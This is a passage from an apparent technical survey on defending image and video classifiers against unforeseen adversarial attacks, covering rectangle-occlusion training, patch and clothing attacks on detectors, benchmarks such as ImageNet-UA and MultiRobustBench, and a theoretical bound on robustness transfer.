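The grey rectangle saves time, because running PGD at every position would be far too slow. Even so, a 70 × 70 square has 961 possible positions on a face image at this spacing, and each needs a full pass through the network. The gradient-guided version computes the gradient of the loss once and scores each candidate rectangle $R$ by

$$s(R) = \sum_{i \in R} (\nabla L_i)^2,$$

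where $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. A high score means that small changes inside the rectangle would affect the loss strongly. The search then tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 highest-scoring positions on a face, or 10 on a sign.

The gradient-guided shortcut loses little robustness compared with exhaustive search. Against the glasses, it was slightly less robust. On stop signs, the best exhaustive result beats the best gradient-guided one by 6.5 points, or fewer than three signs, and the ranking changes with the shape of the rectangle. Averaged over the four numbers of PGD steps that Wu and colleagues tried, exhaustive search led by about four points with square rectangles and trailed by about two with longer ones.

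The headline figure of 90.5% is the best result from 16 DOA variants. Their results after 1,000 attack steps ranged from 71% to 90.5%, with no clear relation to the number of PGD steps. That range is a fairer summary than the maximum. DOA is still well ahead, since even its worst variant beat the best Lp defence, which scored 62.5%.

DOA reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.5 points on faces. Its most robust variant reduced clean accuracy by about six points on signs, more than the PGD curriculum did.

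### How new were the glasses?

DOA's training included neither glasses nor stop-sign stickers, so both attacks were unforeseen by the definition used here. The eyeglass frame leaves the lenses clear, so the rectangle around it is much larger than the frame itself, and the stickers are separate pieces. Training on one solid rectangle therefore doesn't cover either attack in the way that a large L∞ limit covers a smaller one, so the model must have learned something more general than resistance to the exact shapes used in training.

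But these attacks are similar to the one used in training. All of them let the attacker choose any colours within a small part of the image and change nothing elsewhere. They also cover similar areas, about 10% of a face for the training rectangles and 6.5% for the glasses. Wu and colleagues designed ROA after studying what the glasses and sticker attacks had in common. Although the model was not trained on those attacks, its designers knew about them and could choose a training attack that resembled them.

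Wu and colleagues report that DOA also withstood three other masks: a combination of triangles and a circle, one large triangle, and a heart covering 8% of the face. These masks are a better test of whether the defence works against new shapes. DOA also did better than the undefended model against an L0 attack that changes scattered pixels. This is slight evidence that scattered-pixel attacks belong with rectangle attacks rather than with PGD attacks.

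The adversarial patch shows what happens as the attacked area grows. The table gives accuracy on faces.

| Share of the image covered | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 62.0% | 36.3% | 33.8% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| DOA, 100 × 50, exhaustive | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| DOA, 70 × 70, exhaustive | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |
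| DOA, 70 × 70, gradient-guided | 97.5% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 31.3% |

DOA remains effective against patches somewhat larger than its training rectangles, then fails abruptly as they grow. Some of this failure may occur because the patch covers too much of the face for any model to recognise the person. Even so, a defender who trains on rectangles of one size should not expect much protection against patches two and a half times that size.

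### Stickers in training, small changes in the test

Wu and colleagues also did the reverse, testing DOA models against 20-step L∞ attacks. The DOA rows give the range over four variants, and the perturbation limits are on the 0–255 scale.

| Task | Model | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Undefended | 44.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Faces | DOA | 33.4–40.6% | 0.4–3.4% | 0% |
| Faces | PGD curriculum, limit 16 | 88.1% | 83.8% | 73.6% |
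| Signs | Undefended | 89.5% | 61.6% | 24.7% |
| Signs | DOA | 89.5–91.8% | 76.6–79.5% | 39.0–46.9% |
| Signs | PGD curriculum, limit 16 | 95.0% | 92.5% | 86.8% |

They conclude that DOA is "largely unhelpful" against these attacks. That is right for faces, where DOA is slightly worse than no defence at the lowest limit. But it understates the benefit for signs, where DOA adds 15 to 18 points at a limit of 4, about half of what the PGD curriculum adds.

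Image size may explain some of the difference. A face image has 49 times as many colour values as a sign image, so the same limit per value lets the attacker make a much larger total change. If size matters, faces are a better guide to video than signs are, because a video clip has even more values. But the two tasks used different networks, so comparing them can't confirm that size matters.

### Longer searches and better positions

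DOA picks a position with a grey rectangle and then optimises the pattern, so the position may not suit the final pattern. Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, trained a second network to choose both together. On undefended face models, their untargeted attack succeeded 76.4% of the time with patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 64.5% for ROA with exhaustive search. At 10%, close to the size DOA trains on, both succeeded more than 99% of the time, so the weakness in ROA's search matters mainly for small patches. Their results also support using gradient-guided search to save compute, since it lowered ROA's success rate in untargeted attacks by at most 2.2 percentage points compared with exhaustive search.

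A more serious problem is that robustness can fall when the attacker searches for longer than in training. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained classifiers on images of 32 × 32 pixels with 8 × 8 patches, which they kept out of the centre so that they could not hide the object. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained on randomly placed patches had a robust accuracy of 83.3% when the attack ran for 25 steps, as in training. Accuracy was still 81.9% at 100 steps, so an evaluation that stopped there would have missed most of the decline, to 62.1% at 500 steps and 42.8% at 1,000.

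The paper's strongest defence moves each adversarial patch two pixels up, down, left or right during training whenever that raises the loss. This did not reduce accuracy on clean images. The model correctly classified 54.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 89.4% of German traffic signs under the worst of 33 attack runs per image, some of them 1,000 steps long.

The same CIFAR-10 model was wrong only 9.1% of the time against a universal patch (one pattern for all images). Rao and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues used universal patches in DOA's patch test, so the high scores in the table of patch sizes probably overstate DOA's robustness. This objection applies less to the stop-sign result, because that attack ran for up to 1,000 steps and DOA's accuracy barely changed.

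During training, computing time can be better spent on more PGD steps than on searching for a patch position. Rao and colleagues gave every training method the same number of passes through the network. On CIFAR-10, random placement with more PGD steps reached 64.3% robust accuracy against the attack that searched hardest for a position, while the two methods that moved the patch during training reached 37.2% and 43.5%. On traffic signs, one of the two moving methods did best. Lo and Patel's random placement on video is therefore defensible for training.

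### Face masks

Wu's co-authors Tong and Vorobeychik later tested DOA on more networks with Chen and other colleagues. In *FACESEC* (2021), they retrained five face recognition systems with DOA and attacked them with glasses, stickers and coloured face masks. The mask's pattern is a grid of only 16 × 8 colours because coarse cloth can't hold a fine print.

On four of the five systems, the mask attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The retrained VGGFace, the network used in the original DOA results, kept over 70% accuracy against glasses and stickers but was very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, by contrast, DOA cut the mask attack's success from 100% to 24% but did considerably less against glasses and stickers. Each system had only 100 test images, one per person, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

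The mask grid's strength probably comes from the part of the face it covers. It can't come from fine detail, because the grid has only 384 colour values, compared with 14,700 in a 70 × 70 training square. DOA's success against glasses was therefore partly specific to one network and one kind of accessory.

### Patches and clothing on object detectors

Recent work has moved to object detectors, which have to find and label people in a picture. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested person detectors against a patch and two kinds of adversarial clothing, whose patterns cover most of the body. The table gives average precision for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. This score falls when the detector misses people or reports people who are not there.

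| Training | Patch (AdvPatch) | Clothing (AdvTexture) | Clothing (AdvCaT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| L∞ only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patches and L∞ noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT trains the detector on pictures of many kinds of object. It combines faint noise over the whole image with patches on about half of the objects, chosen at random. It divides each patch into small squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It does not train on adversarial clothing, so the last two columns measure robustness to an unforeseen attack.

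These results nearly reverse the earlier ones, because L∞ training helped against clothing attacks and patch training did not help even against patches. But the comparison with DOA is inexact, since PBCAT's main training recipe limits each change inside a patch to 64/255, while DOA allows far larger changes. If the patches-only model used the 64/255 limit, it was not trained on full-strength patches, which may be why it did so badly.

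The benefit of L∞ training also does not hold for every detector. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, it left precision against both kinds of clothing at 0.1 or below. On FCOS, it lowered precision against the patch from 53.9 to 29.9. PBCAT improved on standard training against all three attacks on both detectors, though its precision against AdvTexture on DN-DETR was only 16.8.

Li and colleagues found that training on larger patches, an obvious way to prepare for clothing, weakened a version of PBCAT. Doubling the side of the training patches lowered its score from 78.3 to 63.4 against the patch and from 50.8 to 24.6 against AdvTexture. They guess that a large, strong patch destroys so much of the object that the model has little left to learn from. Faint noise covers the whole image without hiding anything, which would explain why adding it works better than enlarging the patch.

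Larger patches can also defeat defences that don't use adversarial training. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) examines FNC, which suppresses unusually strong signals inside the detector. The defended detector kept an average precision above 53 at the usual patch size, but did no better than an undefended detector against patches designed with FNC in mind and enlarged by a factor of 1.5. It still scored above 60 when the enlarged patches were designed without considering FNC, so non-adaptive testing would not have revealed the failure.

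Some evaluations of patch training show less than they seem to. A comparison in *IPG* (2025) tests a detector before and after patch training, but uses the training patches for the test, so it can't distinguish general robustness from familiarity with those patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tests on held-out patches instead. It repeatedly retrains a detector on patches and then optimises new patches against the retrained detector. Training on several patches in each round, instead of one, made the later detectors more robust to the later patches. However, the held-out patches come from the same optimisation procedure and the same detectors as the training patches, so they are new examples of a known attack and a much easier test than glasses were for DOA.

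## Image benchmarks of attacks unseen in training

A defence that works against one or two new attacks may just happen to suit them, as DOA may have suited attacks using glasses and stickers. A benchmark reduces this risk by testing every model against the same long list of attacks and forbidding defenders to train on any of them.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks unseen in training. It is built on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The benchmark has two versions with different attacks and scores, so their figures can't be compared. The 2019 version added four new attacks: JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise. The 2023 revision has nineteen attacks that its developers describe as not Lp-bounded. They count eighteen as new, including the four from 2019.

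### How to attack with snow

In plain PGD, the attacker adds a change $\delta$ directly to the pixels. In ImageNet-UA, $\delta$ is a list of settings for an image effect $A$, such as snow, and the effect turns the settings into a picture. The allowed set for an image $x$ is

$$S_x^{A,\varepsilon} = \{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad p = 2 \text{ or } \infty.$$

A norm still applies, but it limits each effect's settings rather than the pixels. PGD then searches for the settings that raise the model's loss most. It can do this because every effect has a usable derivative.

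The snow attack starts with scattered points on an empty grid and applies a filter that turns each point into a flake. The attacker chooses each flake's brightness. The fog attack uses the diamond-square algorithm, a computer graphics method that starts with a few widely spaced values and repeatedly fills in the points between them by averaging the neighbours and adding an offset. The attacker adjusts the algorithm's parameters so that the fog is thickest where it most disrupts the model's predictions.

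JPEG compression represents each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the weight of each pattern. The JPEG attack changes these weights, each by no more than a fixed amount, and converts the result back into pixels. The Gabor attack covers the picture with striped noise and optimises the sparse grid of values that generates it.

The effects are fairly mild without the gradient search. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified 55.2% of images correctly with random settings and 1.6% with settings optimised by PGD. In another comparison, accuracy was 74.1% after 1,000 random tries per image and 7.2% after the gradient search.

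### Setting the strengths

A limit of 15 on snow and a limit of 3/255 on JPEG weights have no common unit, so the designers need some other way to make attacks comparable. In the earlier version, they trained models on each attack at six strengths and recorded the accuracy these specialists reached. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the JPEG specialists fell from 85.0% at the weakest strength to 1.1% at the strongest, while the fog specialists fell only from 85.8% to 64.7%. A model's score against attack $A$ was then

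$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)},$$

where Acc is the model's own accuracy and ATA the specialist's. A score of 100 means that the model did as well overall as models trained on that very attack. Adding the accuracies before dividing keeps hopeless strengths from mattering much: the strongest JPEG attack contributes 1.1 to a denominator of 356.2. The summary score, mUAR, averaged the result over L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks.

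The revision replaces these ratios with plain accuracy at a low, medium or high strength, and its main results use medium. To check that medium attacks leave the pictures recognisable, Kaufmann and colleagues had people pick the right label from a list, with four raters per image and a majority vote. People were right on 95.4% of clean images. Under attack they ranged from 80.2% for glitch, which greys the picture and shifts its colours in horizontal bars, to 93.4% for JPEG and Gabor. The mean over the eight attacks is 90.8%. (The paper gives 91.2%, which seems to include the clean images.)

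### Working out one score

The revised score, UA2, is the mean accuracy over eight core attacks at their chosen strengths:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A).$$

The other eleven attacks are for tuning defences and for fuller tests. Here are the eight accuracies for each of three versions of ResNet-50, one undefended and two adversarially trained.

| Attack | Undefended | L∞ training, limit 8/255 | L2 training, limit 5 |
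|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic (warps the picture) | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood (overlays rings) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope (overlays coloured polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel (makes the picture blocky) | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| **UA2** | **1.6%** | **10.0%** | **13.9%** |

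For the L2-trained model, the eight figures add up to 111.1, and an eighth of that is 13.9.

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that L2 training protects better against unforeseen attacks than L∞ training, and recommend it as the baseline. In this comparison, the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Without that row, the L∞ model averages 10.4% and the L2 model 10.2%. JPEG's wave transform preserves Euclidean length up to scaling, so limited changes to the waves' weights produce pixel changes of limited L2 length. This may be why L2 training works so well against this attack.

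Mean accuracy can also look acceptable when a model fails almost completely against one attack. The polygon effect reduces the L2-trained model's accuracy to 0.3%, so its union accuracy, measured against an attacker who can choose any of the eight effects, is at most 0.3%.

### Which training helps

Adversarial training on small pixel changes carries over to some very different attacks. Both trained models in the table resist the snow attack about 15% of the time, while the undefended model almost never does. In the earlier version, L2 training raised mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7, with large gains on every attack except fog. Training on L2 and L∞ attacks together took twice as much computation and reached 50.9.

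The advantage of L2 over L∞ training varies with the models compared. On ImageNet, a weaker L2 model scored 12.2% on UA2, while a weaker L∞ model with roughly equal clean accuracy scored 7.9%. On CIFAR-10, L2 training scored 45.8% and L∞ training 41.5%, but the two methods scored about the same (51.2% and 51.5%) after a vast number of generated images were added to the training set and both perturbation limits were halved.

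Stronger L∞ training can also reduce robustness to unseen attacks. In the earlier version, mUAR and L∞ robustness both rose up to a training limit of 4/255, but from 8/255 upwards mUAR fell while L∞ robustness kept rising. Testing only against L∞ attacks would have missed this decline. The revision doesn't reproduce the decline, because UA2 rose from 7.9% to 10.0% between limits of 4/255 and 8/255. However, it reports no ResNet-50 trained at a higher limit.

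L2 training made the ResNet-50 more accurate on snow optimised by an attacker, but less accurate on snow with random settings. On the random snow, it classified 43.2% of images correctly, 12 percentage points below the undefended model.

Data augmentation, which varies the training images without running any attack, gives smaller and less consistent gains. CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another, raised UA2 from 1.6% to 6.1%. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, raised mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 in the earlier version, but its UA2 in the revision was only 3.5%. One likely reason is that the earlier score includes weak attacks, under which even an undefended network keeps some accuracy. The earlier attacks also aimed for one random wrong label, which makes them easier to resist than attacks that succeed with any wrong label.

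Augmentation helps more when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training with a limit of 4/255 scored 37.3%. Adding PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, raised this to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Some methods designed for unforeseen attacks also beat Lp training. On a 100-class test, L2 training scored 25.0%, while training with a limit on perceived difference scored 26.2%, or 29.5% with variation regularisation.

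The largest differences come from the choice of model.

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| Swin-base, undefended | 85.3% | 0.0% | 15.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
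| ViT-base, L∞ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, undefended | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Swin-base, a transformer with no adversarial training, outperformed both adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Model size helps. In the ConvNeXt-V2 family of convolutional networks, UA2 rose from 9.8% with 28.6 million parameters to 19.1% with 198 million. Self-supervised pretraining (learning from images without labels) seems to help as well. ConvNeXt-V1 models, which lack it, scored 5.1% and 10.6% at about the same two sizes. However, V2 also has a new normalisation layer, which may explain some of the difference.

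### L∞ robustness is a weak predictor

Adversarially trained models that are more robust to Lp attacks also tend to have higher UA2. Kaufmann and colleagues plot this relationship but give no coefficient. The correlation between L∞ accuracy and UA2 across the ten models in their main table works out at about 0.44, so one measure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. This figure is rough because the ten are a selection of strong models and baselines. Four of them have 0% L∞ accuracy, but their UA2 scores range from 1.6% to 19.2%.

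DINOv2's top score of 27.7% may be inflated, because the eight core attacks use plain PGD. Its accuracy under L∞ PGD fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% as the limit rose from 2/255 to 8/255, and such a small drop is one of Athalye's warning signs for obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack, a package of stronger attacks that adjust their own step size, cut its accuracy to 0.0% at every limit. At a limit of 4/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest AutoAttack as a comparison for future work.

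### Nine attack types at twenty strengths

UA2 averages over attacks at a single strength each. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at twenty strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Three of the types are L1, L2 and L∞ attacks (L1 limits the sum of all the changes). Of the other six, one recolours the image, two move its pixels slightly, two alter its JPEG weights, and one stays within a set LPIPS distance of the original image. LPIPS uses a neural network to approximate how different two pictures look to people.

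Like the earlier ImageNet-UA, they compare each model with specialists. For a model $h$ and an attack $P$, the competitiveness ratio is

$$\mathrm{CR}(h;P) = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},$$

where $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on $P$ itself. A model that is right 30% of the time where the specialist manages 60% scores 50. The specialist is a small network, so a larger model can exceed 100. Dai and colleagues then report both the mean over all the attacks and the lowest value.

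The highest mean ratio to the specialist's accuracy is 67.76%, and the highest minimum is 3.30%. Since the specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, even the model with the highest minimum is right at most 3.3% of the time under some attack, while guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. A model can therefore average two-thirds of a specialist's accuracy and still have no useful protection against at least one of the attacks.

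Attacks that move pixels cause most of the difficulty. The best average for any model was 38.48 over the elastic attacks and 50.35 for StAdv, the other pixel-moving attack. Neither result came from a model with one of the three best overall means.

The overall winner trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks with additional data. Without that data, the same method scored 63.54, below the 65.44 of a model trained only on L2 attacks with a million synthetic images. In a separate experiment with LPIPS training, extra data again raised the mean but left the lowest value about the same. Longer training raised the mean but reduced the lowest value, because the model became less robust to elastic attacks.

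Dai and colleagues also measure how abruptly robustness changes between attacks of similar difficulty:

$$L_\alpha(h) = \max_{P_1,P_2}\ \frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}, \qquad |s(P_1)-s(P_2)| \le \alpha.$$

$P_1$ is an attack from training, $P_2$ is any other attack in the test, and $s$ is the specialist's error. With $\alpha$ set to three percentage points, the model with the best worst-case performance has a constant of 4,947. If accuracy and error are in the same units, a constant that large requires two attacks whose specialists' errors differ by at most 0.02 points, which is two of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set. The idea is sensible, but a near-tie between two specialists can dominate the result.

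### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Few developers now train an image classifier from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers the more common case of adversarially fine-tuning a pretrained network on a small dataset. It compares 1,440 combinations of 40 pretrained networks (5 to 90 million parameters), two training losses, three ways of fine-tuning and six datasets, including photographs of pets, cars and aircraft.

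All training uses L∞ attacks with a limit of 4/255. One loss is ordinary adversarial training, and the other is TRADES:

$$L(x,y) = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

The cross-entropy term CE rewards correct answers on clean images. The KL term measures how much the model's output changes when the attack turns $x$ into $x'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL term.

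The twelve adversarial tests run each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately under an L1 limit of 75, an L2 limit of 2 and an L∞ limit of 4/255. The study describes its test conditions as unseen, but the four L∞ tests use the same norm and limit as the training. Only the other eight are unforeseen, and all of them are Lp-bounded. The study also tests each model on eleven kinds of non-adversarial damage, such as blur, noise and snow.

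The study ranks the models by adding up five accuracies on each of six datasets, for a maximum score of 30. The five are accuracy on clean images, under attacks in each of the three norms, and under ordinary image damage. The best model, a large ConvNeXt pretrained with labels on about 22,000 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned with TRADES, scored 19.79, an average of 66%. The best medium model averaged about 55% and the best small one about 53%. Convolutional networks did best on every dataset, despite the attention transformers have received.

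Dai and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size, and suggest that larger networks overfit the attack used in training. In their LPIPS training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Pretraining on large datasets may protect large models from this overfitting, which would reconcile the two results, but neither group tested this.

The best pretraining depends on how much fine-tuning the developer can do. Updating the whole network for 50 passes through the data worked best after ordinary supervised pretraining. With only five passes, or with updates to the final layer alone, networks with adversarial pretraining took the top three places. The best total from 50-pass updates to the whole network was 61% higher than the best from five passes and 53% higher than the best from final-layer updates.

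*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends changing the loss between adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning, because the best adversarially pretrained model used different losses for the two stages on five of the six datasets. But all five used ordinary adversarial training for pretraining and TRADES for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with TRADES did better in general.

Across all 80 combinations of network and loss in the full method, models ranked similarly across test conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.795. The average was 0.850 for large models and 0.611 for small ones. The overall correlation is much stronger than the one between L∞ accuracy and UA2, which is unsurprising because the new attacks here differ from the old ones only in their norm.

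### The nearest equivalents to attacks on video

All three studies use still images, so none of their attacks can vary over time as a lamp or a moving patch does. Nobody printed or filmed the attacks. The table lists the closest image attack to each video attack and includes the eleven extra attacks in ImageNet-UA.

| Attack on video | Kaufmann and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | *A Guide to Robust Generalization* |
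|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L∞, reported outside the score | L∞ | L∞, as in training |
| SPA | snow | L1 | L1 |
| ROA | kaleidoscope, prison bars | none | none |
| AF | prison bars | none | none |
| Flickering lamp | colour shift (HSV), fog | recolouring | brightness, not optimised |
| Printed texture | none | none | none |

The L1 tests are a fair match for SPA. A limit of 75 lets the attacker turn 25 pixels from black to white, anywhere in the image. Prison bars are a poor match for ROA, although patch attacks inspired them. The attack lays grey bars across the picture and optimises only the bars, but its medium limit is 0.03. If that applies to pixel values, the bars stay almost plain grey, whereas ROA allows any colour. Prison bars are also among the extra attacks, which don't count towards UA2.

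Kaleidoscope does count, and it is the core attack most like covering part of the scene with solid objects. L∞ training did worst against it. The trained ResNet-50 classified 0.7% of the images correctly and the trained ConvNeXt-base 2.5%, while the undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large reached 16.1%. People still recognised 93.0% of these images, so the polygons had not hidden the objects. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that L∞ training gave limited protection against glasses, although kaleidoscope places its polygons at random and gives the attacker much less control over their colours than a sticker would.

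## A bound on how far robustness carries over

Benchmarks show how much robustness carries over to new attacks, but not why. A year before MultiRobustBench, three of its developers derived an upper limit on how much worse a model can do against a new attack than against the one used in training (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022, *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*).

### Source, target and variation

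Let $S(x)$ be the set of inputs that the training attack can make from $x$, and $T(x)$ the set available to the attacker at test time. Dai and colleagues call these the source and the target. Both contain $x$ itself. The robust loss of a model $f$ over a set $N$ is the average loss when the attacker picks the worst allowed input each time:

$$L_N(f) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\ \max_{x'\in N(x)} \ell\big(f(x'),y\big).$$

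In their framework, an attack is unforeseen only if the target contains all of the source and more, which is stricter than the usual meaning of "unforeseen".

The defender can only measure the source loss on a finite training set, written $\hat L_S$. The difference between that figure and the loss under the new attack has two parts:

$$L_T(f) - \hat L_S(f) = \big(L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big) + \big(L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big).$$

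The first bracket is the extra loss due to the new attack, and the new bound limits it. The second is ordinary overfitting to the training examples.

To state the bound, they split the model into a feature extractor $h$ and a classifier $g$ that turns the features into an answer, so that $f(x)=g(h(x))$. In their main experiments the features are the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. The variation of $h$ over a set $N$ is

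$$\mathcal V(h,N) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\ \max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

This is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an input, averaged over the data.

### The bound and its proof

If $S(x)\subseteq T(x)$ for essentially every input, then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(h,T).$$

The constant $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change as the model's output moves, and $\sigma$ limits how fast the output of $g$ can change as the features move. When the features are the logits, $g$ does nothing and $\sigma$ is 1. The proof has three steps:

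1. For one input, let $x_1$ be the target point with the highest loss and $x_2$ the source point with the highest loss. The gap is the difference between these two losses.
2. That difference is at most $\rho\,\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2$, which is at most $\rho\sigma\,\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$.
3. Because the target contains the source, both points lie in $T(x)$, so their features are no further apart than the furthest pair in $T(x)$. Averaging over the data gives the variation.

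This version ignores the source, so it allows a gap even when source and target are identical. Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter one:

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{z\in T(x)}\ \mathrm{dist}_h\big(z,S(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{dist}_h(z,S(x))$ is the distance from the features of a target point $z$ to the nearest features of any source point. If every target point has the same features as some source point, the bound is zero.

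The defender can't compute either limit without knowing the target. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function $s$, which is an increasing function that satisfies $s(0)=0$ and $\mathcal V(h,T)\le s(\mathcal V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor $h$ under consideration. If such a function exists, reducing variation over the known attack also lowers the limit for the unknown attack.

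Sometimes no expansion function exists. If a defender trains only on clean inputs, source variation is zero for every network, so it can't be used to bound target variation. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for linear features, under a condition on their weights, when both attacks are norm-bounded. For neural networks they have only measurements. They plotted source against target variation for 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 per source attack, and could draw a straight line above all the points. This is encouraging, but another network could still lie above the line.

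### Predicted and measured losses

Dai and colleagues used the slopes of such lines to predict the loss of CIFAR-10 models under new attacks. For a model trained on L∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255, they predicted a loss of 12.85 at a limit of 16/255, but the measured loss was 2.44.

A model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.30. Ten of the twelve predicted upper limits are above that, so they don't rule out a model that does no better than guessing. The other two, 1.91 and 1.16, are below the losses they were supposed to limit, 1.93 and 1.51. A valid upper limit can't be below the loss, so the calculation must have underestimated some quantity. This may be the variation, because a gradient search may miss the furthest pair.

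Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict losses poorly. The theory is more useful as a reason to try a new training method.

### Training for low variation

Variation regularisation adds the source variation to the adversarial training loss:

$$\min_{f=g\circ h}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell\big(f(x'),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

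The new term has weight $\lambda$, and setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary adversarial training. PGD estimates the second maximum by perturbing two copies of the image at once to push their features apart.

The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The columns for new attacks show union accuracy with the training attack, to keep the target larger than the source. StAdv shifts pixels slightly. The last column combines all of these attacks with one that recolours the image.

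| Training attack | λ | Clean | Training attack alone | With L∞, 12/255 | With L2, limit 1 | With StAdv | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, limit 0.5 | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L2, limit 0.5 | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| L∞, limit 8/255 | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L∞, limit 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

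The gain against StAdv is large, and repeating the training with three random seeds confirmed it. But the L∞ model lost almost ten points of clean accuracy and gained nothing against L2 attacks. All of these attacks make small changes across the whole image. Dai and colleagues also list tests with JPEG, elastic and other attacks, but none with a patch attack.

### From small changes to a patch

The bound doesn't apply directly to PGD and ROA on video, because neither attack's set of perturbations contains the other's. For a model trained on PGD, the target set has to be the union of the two. A limit on the loss over the union also limits the loss under ROA alone.

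If variation over the PGD set is low, the features change little as long as every pixel value stays within 4/255 of the clean clip. A patch can change a pixel from black to white, which is about 64 times as far. A chain of 32 overlapping PGD sets, each 8/255 wide, would span that distance. If the features varied by at most $v$ within each set, the patch could move them by at most $32v$. But training reduces variation only around clean clips, and the features may change sharply around the intermediate clips, which contain a partly formed patch.

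A linear map has the same slope at every point, so the theorem for linear features applies even to perturbations as large as a patch. It covers only norm-bounded sets, so ROA must be enclosed in an L2 ball with a radius of about 329, the largest L2 norm an ROA perturbation can have on a clip. With these budgets, the formula in the proof gives an upper bound on the target variation that is at least 21,000 times the source variation, which is too loose to have any practical use.

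### A toy model of four attacks

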